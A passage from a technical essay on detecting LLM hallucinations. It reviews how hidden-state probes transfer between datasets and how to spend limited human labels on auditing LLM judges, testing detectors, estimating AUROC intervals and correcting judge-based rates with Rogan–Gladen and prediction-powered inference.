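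Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was no better. Logistic regression averaged 0.52 when trained on one task and tested on another. But the researchers used the layer that worked best on the pooled data, and in that experiment the regression averaged only 0.58 even when trained and tested on the same task, so there was little performance to lose in transfer.

The SQuAD experiment changes the labelling as well as the domain. People labelled the RAGTruth responses, and a long response with one unsupported detail counts as a hallucination. For SQuAD, a Llama-3-70B judge compared short answers with reference answers, and any answer that differs from the reference counts as a hallucination. Some of the failure could come from this change of rule. Testing a detector trained on RAGTruth on SQuAD answers that people had labelled under RAGTruth's rule would separate the two causes.

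Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that methods based on model internals are unlikely to generalize to unseen data, but they add that their results don't prove that such generalization is impossible. They recommend comparing any new detector with simple rules based on features of the training set and with a plain linear classifier.

### Better transfer between similar datasets

An earlier study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), tested transfer between tasks that were labelled in the same way. Llama-2-13B summarized news, held conversations based on a given fact and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators per response marked the smallest span that would need changing, using one set of guidelines for all three tasks. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states reached an F1 above 90% on two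 of the tasks, but did poorly when trained on one task and tested on another. A change in who assigned the labels can't explain the poor transfer, although an unsupported claim in a summary and a wrong price range for a restaurant may still be different kinds of error.

The classifiers also did poorly when trained on edited examples and tested on errors that the model had made by itself. The researchers had created many of the edited examples by changing the source so that an existing response no longer matched it. Those responses contained no trace of a model making an error.

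In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) changed the training labels but kept the classifier, a logistic regression on the model's hidden states. The baseline predicts whether an answer is correct, while the alternative predicts whether the model's answers to the question would vary in meaning. To label questions for the alternative, the researchers sampled ten answers to each and calculated their semantic entropy. The entropy is 1.28 for the ten answers about the 1948 Winter Olympics, which split four, three, two and one among four countries, and would be 0 if all ten were identical. A cut-off then turns these values into "high" and "low" labels.

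This method needs no gold answers, and the trained classifier can score a single answer without further samples. Kossen and colleagues found that it detected hallucinations on new tasks better than the classifier trained on correctness. They argue that uncertainty should be easier to predict from the model's hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts. Like other agreement methods, this one misses errors that the model always repeats.

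*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable transfer results for a hidden-state detector. Its detector uses how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, rather than the state itself. Each layer of a language model updates the state through attention, which moves information between tokens, and through a feed-forward network, which adds stored knowledge. The ICR score compares the direction of the update with the attention pattern. A low score means attention accounts for most of the change, and a high score points to stored knowledge. The classifier receives one averaged score per layer, which is a few dozen numbers instead of the roughly 4,000 in a hidden state.

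Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on each of four datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA) and tested it on the others. AUROC never fell below 0.66. The average drop from the training dataset to the others was 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for semantic entropy probes. They attribute their method's advantage to signals that don't depend on the dataset.

SAPLMA's AUROC fell by about a tenth here and by about a quarter between RAGTruth and SQuAD, so the choice of datasets seems to matter more than the choice of detector. Three of Zhang and colleagues' datasets contain questions with short factual answers, while RAGTruth also contains summaries and business descriptions. SAPLMA can do better than chance on SQuAD, since it scored between 0.69 and 0.72 when trained there, depending on the model.

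The semantic entropy probes' larger drop is unexpected given Kossen and colleagues' finding. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and datasets, and SAPLMA is not the linear classifier that Kossen and colleagues used as their baseline. But the advantage of training on entropy may be smaller or less general than their study suggested.

### No common signal, or training that was too narrow

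The detectors may fail because hallucinations in different domains share no features that a classifier could detect. Or such features may exist, but classifiers trained on one dataset instead learn easier cues specific to that dataset.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models ready-made correct and hallucinated answers from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets and recorded the hidden states. For each dataset, they averaged the states for each class and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Scoring answers by their position along this direction gave a mean AUROC of 0.83. When they removed the direction, AUROC fell to 0.50. A regularized logistic regression on the full hidden state reached 0.95.

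The directions for different datasets had little to do with each other. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.12. A rough calculation shows what that means for transfer. If the states are normally distributed with equal spread in all directions, and the class averages lie *d* standard deviations apart, a detector that uses a direction at angle θ to the right one has

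$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lee and colleagues measured values of *d* between 1.2 and 1.6. With *d* = 1.4, the right direction gives 0.84, close to their average, and one with a cosine of 0.12 gives 0.55. That is about what Dubanowska and colleagues found on SQuAD. Real hidden states spread very unevenly, so the agreement may be partly luck.

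Lee and colleagues interpret the near-perpendicular directions as different types of hallucination, such as missing knowledge and exaggeration of a source, rather than accidents of the datasets. They point out that answer length alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.61, that the pattern appears in all three models, and that pushing one model's states along the direction made it less truthful on TruthfulQA. The last result is the strongest evidence, but it covers only one model and one dataset. The recurrence across models is weaker evidence because all three were given the same texts and would react to the same quirks of wording.

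Lee and colleagues' pilot experiment also counts against this interpretation. They applied the direction learned from ready-made TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The AUROC was 0.48, and the direction that separated the generated answers had a cosine of −0.10 with the original. The benchmark was the same, and the main change was that the model had written the answers instead of reading them, so a difference between domains can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues accept that their geometry doesn't carry over to generated text. They also ran ICR Probe on their ready-made answers, where it averaged only 0.58, though they note that its designers built it for text the model generates.

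The evidence so far fits narrow training better than a complete lack of shared signal across domains. Detectors score well above chance when transferred between short-answer datasets, and also in HalluCounter's cross-dataset runs, despite their gaps. The signal that carries over seems to be mainly the model's uncertainty, which is why agreement scores and entropy labels do relatively well. None of these studies has shown a shared signal for unsupported details in summaries or business descriptions.

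A fairer test would keep one labelling rule, train the classifier on several datasets of generated answers and measure AUROC on one left out of training. If the score rises with more training datasets, the earlier training was too narrow. If it stays near 0.5 while a classifier trained on the left-out dataset does well, the signal is local to each dataset. Lee and colleagues propose something similar, a detector that combines the directions from several reference datasets, but leave it for future work. They also cite *DRIFT*, a 2026 paper by Bhatnagar and colleagues that reports successful transfer between datasets of freely generated answers. For now, Lee and colleagues recommend recalibrating the detector on a modest set of labelled examples from each new domain.

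## Where to spend a limited number of human labels

Recalibrating a detector for each new domain takes human labels, which are expensive. Liu and colleagues paid about 84 cents per item to have each one judged several times. At that rate, 1,000 labelled answers cost $840, and long answers that need a web search for every claim would cost more. Those 1,000 labels could be used to audit the LLM judge, or to test the detector, set its threshold or train it.

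### Audit, test, threshold, training

| Use | What the labels provide | Rough number | Risk of going without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the judge | Its error rate on each class | 100–200 per domain | A bad prompt mislabels the whole training set |
| Testing the detector | An AUROC that doesn't depend on the judge | A few hundred, half from each class | Nobody knows whether the detector works |
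| Setting the threshold | One cut-off | About 100 correct answers | Far too many flags, or too few |
| Training | Fewer wrong labels | Thousands | Usually a slightly weaker detector |

The audit should come first because its results can affect every later step. Forty human labels would have been enough to notice that GPT-5.4, with the faithfulness prompt, flagged nearly all of Mistral-7B's correct answers. Changing the prompt takes almost no work at that stage, but if the judge has already labelled half a million answers, it has to label them all again.

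The test set is the next priority for human labels, since nothing else can replace them there. Judge labels alone would not have revealed that HalluCounter's BERT classifier collapsed when it used all six scores.

One human label can serve both to audit the judge and to test the detector if both process the same answer. But the judge will look more accurate than it is on answers whose labels were used to revise its prompt, so the final error rates should come from fresh answers.

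Setting a threshold needs fewer labels because it is a single number. To hold the false-positive rate to 10%, the detector's owner can score answers that humans have labelled correct and set the threshold so that 90% of them fall below it. The false-positive rate in use then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 100 correct answers, or 5.5 points with 30. These answers should not also be in the test set.

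A sensible split of 1,000 labels in one domain might be 150 for revising the judge's prompt, 250 for setting the threshold, and 600 for the test and final audit, with none used for training.

### How large a test has to be

Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of *A* measured on *n*ₕ hallucinated and *n*꜀ correct answers, it is

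$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_h-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_h\,n_c}}$$

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two random hallucinated answers both score above one correct answer, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) the probability that one hallucinated answer scores above two correct ones. For an AUROC of 0.70, the formula gives:

| Hallucinated | Correct | Standard error | 95% interval |
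|---|---|---|---|
| 970 | 30 | 0.041 | 0.62–0.78 |
| 150 | 30 | 0.047 | 0.61–0.79 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.041 | 0.62–0.78 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.033 | 0.64–0.76 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.016 | 0.67–0.73 |

A test of 160 answers, half correct and half hallucinated, is as precise as a test of 1,000 answers in which only 30 are correct. With 30 correct answers, labeling more hallucinated answers can't bring the standard error below 0.040.

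About 250 balanced labels per domain are enough to show that a detector has fallen from 0.70 to chance, but too few to confirm a difference of 0.02, the gain HalluCounter's trees got from better training labels. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,350 labeled answers of each class.

### Ten answers to one question

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, as does standard inference for AUROC, according to *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023). The 19,560 answers in HalluCounter's human-annotated test come from only 1,956 questions. When a model answers "Norway" four times to the question about the 1948 Winter Olympics, all four answers get the same label and nearly the same score, so the fourth adds almost no information.

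For an average such as accuracy, the effective number of independent answers is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if answers to the same question are unrelated and 1 if they are interchangeable. If *ρ* were 0.5, HalluCounter's 19,560 answers would be worth about 3,560 independent ones. At 0.9 they would be worth 2,150. Correlations that high do occur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a mean correlation of 0.90, so about 40 questions count as one.

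AUROC isn't a simple average, so it is easier to get its interval by resampling whole questions. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes this procedure, the cluster bootstrap, for diagnostic tests with several observations per subject. For HalluCounter it would go as follows:

1. Draw 1,956 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
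2. Keep all ten answers to each drawn question, with their labels and scores.
3. Calculate the AUROC.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

The interval comes out too narrow when there are few groups (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026). Nearly 2,000 questions are plenty, but the four Kaggle question sets are too few to support an interval for new domains. The usual interval formulas for accuracy also work poorly on small tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors that allow for clustering. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

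Anyone buying new labels should spread them over many questions. If the correlation between labels within a question, *ρ*, is 0.5, labelling ten answers to each of 100 questions gives the equivalent of 182 independent labels, while labelling one answer to each of 1,000 questions gives 1,000. The detector can still compare ten answers per question even if people label only one. Identical answers to a question can also share a label.

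Repeating a question to the judge is no substitute for asking it different questions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

### Finding the rare class

In a domain where 97% of answers are hallucinated, people would need to label about 16,700 random answers to find 500 correct ones, at a cost of about $14,000. A judge can narrow the search. If it had the error rates from Fujikawa and Sato's audit, 8.5% false positives and 0.46% false negatives, it would pass about 319 of 10,000 such answers, and about 275 of those would be correct. People could label all 319 and a random 319 of the 9,681 that the judge flagged. These 638 answers would include about 276 correct ones, compared with about 19 in a random sample of the same size.

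This sample no longer resembles the domain, so each answer needs a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection. Passed answers have a weight of 1 and flagged answers a weight of about 30. In the AUROC calculation, each pair of answers counts in proportion to the product of their weights. Without weights, hallucinations the judge missed would make up 12% of the hallucinated answers, although their share in the domain is 0.5%. If the detector tends to miss the same hallucinations, the unweighted AUROC will be misleading.

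The weights make the result less precise, because each correct answer among the flagged ones counts as 30. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.70, I roughly calculate that the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is smaller than the 0.041 from 1,000 random labels. Labelling more of the flagged answers would reduce their weight.

If people instead select examples at random within each true class, for example by discarding some of a set they have already labelled, AUROC needs no weights, but precision and average precision still do.

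### Correcting the judge's hallucination rate

A judge's labels can also give a fairly precise estimate of how common hallucinations are, provided that someone corrects for its errors. The simplest correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. If the judge flags a share *s* of answers and has a false-positive rate *f* and a false-negative rate *m*, the estimated true rate is

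$$\hat{p}=\frac{s-f}{1-f-m}$$

If a judge with the audit's error rates flags 30% of 10,000 answers, the estimated hallucination rate is (0.30 − 0.085)/(1 − 0.085 − 0.0046), or 23.6%. This is consistent with the 30% flag rate: among 1,000 answers, 236 of them hallucinated, the judge would flag 235 of the hallucinated answers and 65 of the 764 correct ones, for a total of 300.

The error rates are themselves estimates, so the corrected figure has two sources of uncertainty. With *n* judge-labelled answers and an audit of *n*꜀ correct and *n*ₕ hallucinated ones, the variance is approximately

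$$\frac{1}{(1-f-m)^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+(1-\hat p)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{n_c}+\hat p^2\frac{m(1-m)}{n_h}\right]$$

An audit of 100 answers from each class would give an interval of about 23.6% ± 4.7 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so most of the audit labels should go to correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' allocation rule gives about ten correct answers per hallucinated one here, which would narrow the interval to ± 3.6 points with the same 200 labels. Because the best allocation isn't known in advance, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten answers per class.

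If the judge is poor, the denominator is small and the correction magnifies every error. For GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt on Mistral-7B's answers, 1 − *f* − *m* is 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in *s* becomes an error of about 50 points in the corrected estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that when a judge's two error rates are equal and above about 15%, human labels alone give a more precise estimate. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone.

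The estimator can also return impossible values. Fujikawa and Sato's judge flagged 3.6% of Llama-3.3-70B's long LongFact answers, and correcting that figure with the error rates from the TruthfulQA audit gives −5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows the common practice of replacing such values with zero, but a clearly negative value is a useful warning that the error rates don't apply to these answers.

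That paper also has a good method for computing the interval. It used 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments to correct a model's labels on 65,704 pairs. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new error rates to reflect the small calibration set, and applied the correction again. For a detector's data, questions would be resampled instead of papers.

### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

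Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on a small human-labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's result on the large set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). In all of the paper's applications, confidence intervals computed by treating a model's predictions as true labels missed the correct value.

Suppose the judge flags 30% of 10,000 answers, and people label another 200 drawn at random from the same source. The judge labels those 200 as well:

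| | Human: hallucinated | Human: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucinated | 51 | 15 |
| Judge: correct | 1 | 133 |

- By the human labels, 52 of the 200 are hallucinated (26%).
- By the judge's labels, 66 are hallucinated (33%), so the judge overstates the rate by 7 points.
- Subtracting 7 points from the judge's 30% on the large set gives an estimate of 23%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 26%. The judge flagged more answers in the small sample than in the large set, which suggests that the sample contained more hallucinations by chance, and the method corrects for this. The standard error falls from 3.1 percentage points to 2.0. Human labels alone would need about 485 answers to reach the same standard error.

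A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

$$\hat{p}=h+\lambda\,(s_{\text{large}}-s_{\text{small}})$$

Here *h* is the human rate in the small sample, and the two *s* terms are the judge's rates in the large and small sets. Setting *λ* = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best *λ* in this example is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 23.8% with a standard error of 1.8 points, about the same as from 590 human labels alone.

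The saving in human labels depends on how closely the judge's scores match human scores. For comparisons between translation systems, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the automatic and human score differences. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule for a single average, but its formulas become unreliable below 20 human labels and don't yet cover clustered data. In the example the correlation is 0.82, so the method saves about two thirds of the labels.

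Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that PPI++ with the best *λ* is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. PPI++ also works better with a bad judge, because *λ* shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels.

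The same method can correct a detector's test results. Each cell of the confusion matrix is an average, such as the share of answers that are both flagged by the detector and hallucinated, so one can correct each cell and then calculate precision and recall. Correcting AUROC is less direct, but one could take the judge-based AUROC on the large set, add the difference between the human-based and judge-based AUROCs on the small set, and resample questions to get a confidence interval. Unlike inverting the noise formula of Menon and colleagues, this doesn't require the judge's errors to be independent of the detector's.

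### Error rates that change between domains

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the audit and the large set, though the base rates may differ. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average overstatement is the same in both, but this usually changes with the base rate. In Fujikawa and Sato's audit, where 47% of answers were incorrect, the judge overstated the rate by 4.3 points. Subtracting that from a judged rate of 30% gives 25.7%, but the correct figure is 23.6% if the error rates are constant.

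Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, but constant error rates are a lot to ask of a judge. GPT-5-mini's rates with the factual-correctness prompt, calculated from the counts that Valjakka and colleagues published, depend on which model wrote the answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.9% | 18.4% |
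| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.8% | 15.7% |

The judge flagged 53.7% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated, and the annotator marked 51.0%. Correcting the judge's figure with Rogan–Gladen, based on an audit of the judge on Gemma-2-9B's answers, would give 63.1% and increase the error from 2.7 points to 12.1. Prediction-powered inference with the same Gemma-2-9B audit would give 57.0%, which is also worse than no correction.

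A judge's errors can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an LLM judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates shared between the models, put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with 1 − *f* − *m* at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value.

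Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − *f* − *m* for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. A difference close to zero doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare the models accurately. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

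The safest approach is to have humans label a random sample from each domain and each model, and to apply prediction-powered inference to each sample separately. The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful when an older audit has a different base rate, but only after checking that the error rates still hold. With too few labels to check this, reporting the raw rate with the audit is more honest than reporting a corrected rate.

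### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

An audit gives error rates but doesn't settle how low they must be. One reasonable standard is the performance of another human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM each match the remaining annotators. The LLM passes if it does at least as well as the left-out person in at least half of these comparisons, after a small allowance for being cheaper.

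That test works best when the same people label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need the same annotators throughout. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's label and measures how agreement changes. By default, the LLM passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. If the annotators' agreement score is 0.83, as in HalluCounter's human test, the test must rule out a drop below about 0.81.

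Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the model–dataset pairs with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as a typical annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

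Passing the test is good evidence for using the judge on similar data, but any correction still requires the confusion matrix. The test also can't detect a mistake that the model and the annotators share, such as a popular misconception that nobody looked up. The result means little if the annotators hardly agree with one another, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when inter-annotator agreement is below 0.2.

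### Human labels in the training set

There is little direct evidence on training a hallucination detector with a few human labels mixed into many judge labels. Arithmetic suggests that adding the human labels has almost no effect. HalluCounter's training set for quiz questions has about 247,000 judge-labelled answers, and the judge disagreed with people on 10.6% of the pilot. At that rate, about 26,000 labels are wrong, and relabelling 500 random answers by hand would fix about 53 of them. Giving each human label 100 times the weight of a judge label would raise the human labels' share of the total weight to 17%, but a flexible classifier might then memorize those 500 answers.

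Human labels could have more effect if they were used to set a few numbers that affect every training label. For example, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* weights its machine labellers using a small set of labels from stronger models, which a few hundred human labels could replace.

A small classifier could also be trained on human labels alone, which may be realistic. HalluCounter's trees take only six scores as input and might need no more than a few hundred examples. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), classifiers built on pretrained models of chest X-rays often reached competitive accuracy with 50 to 100 positive examples per condition. Hallucinations may be harder to learn, but the study's method would still apply. It involves training on 20 and then 40 positive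 examples, fitting a curve to the AUROCs, and extrapolating to see whether more labels are worth buying.

Labels used for training can also serve other purposes. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) divides a small labelled set into parts, trains a model on all but one part, uses the remaining part to correct the model's predictions, and repeats this with each part held out in turn. This gave more precise estimates than setting aside a fixed fraction of the labels for training. A detector's owner can rotate labels in the same way to train and test a small classifier, keeping all answers to a question in the same part.

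If the audit is good, there is a strong case for training on judge labels alone. On both TRIVIA+ and HalluCounter, replacing a whole set of training labels with more accurate ones improved the detectors only slightly. Several hundred human labels would replace only a small fraction of a large training set, but when used for testing, they can be enough to estimate a detector's AUROC to within a few hundredths.

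A good audit result is a low overall error rate in the LLM labels, with errors about equally common in short and long answers, in each domain and for each model that wrote the answers. If the errors are concentrated in long answers, the cheapest remedy is a better prompt. If that fails, human training labels are worth buying for long answers, where each one is more likely to correct a mistake.
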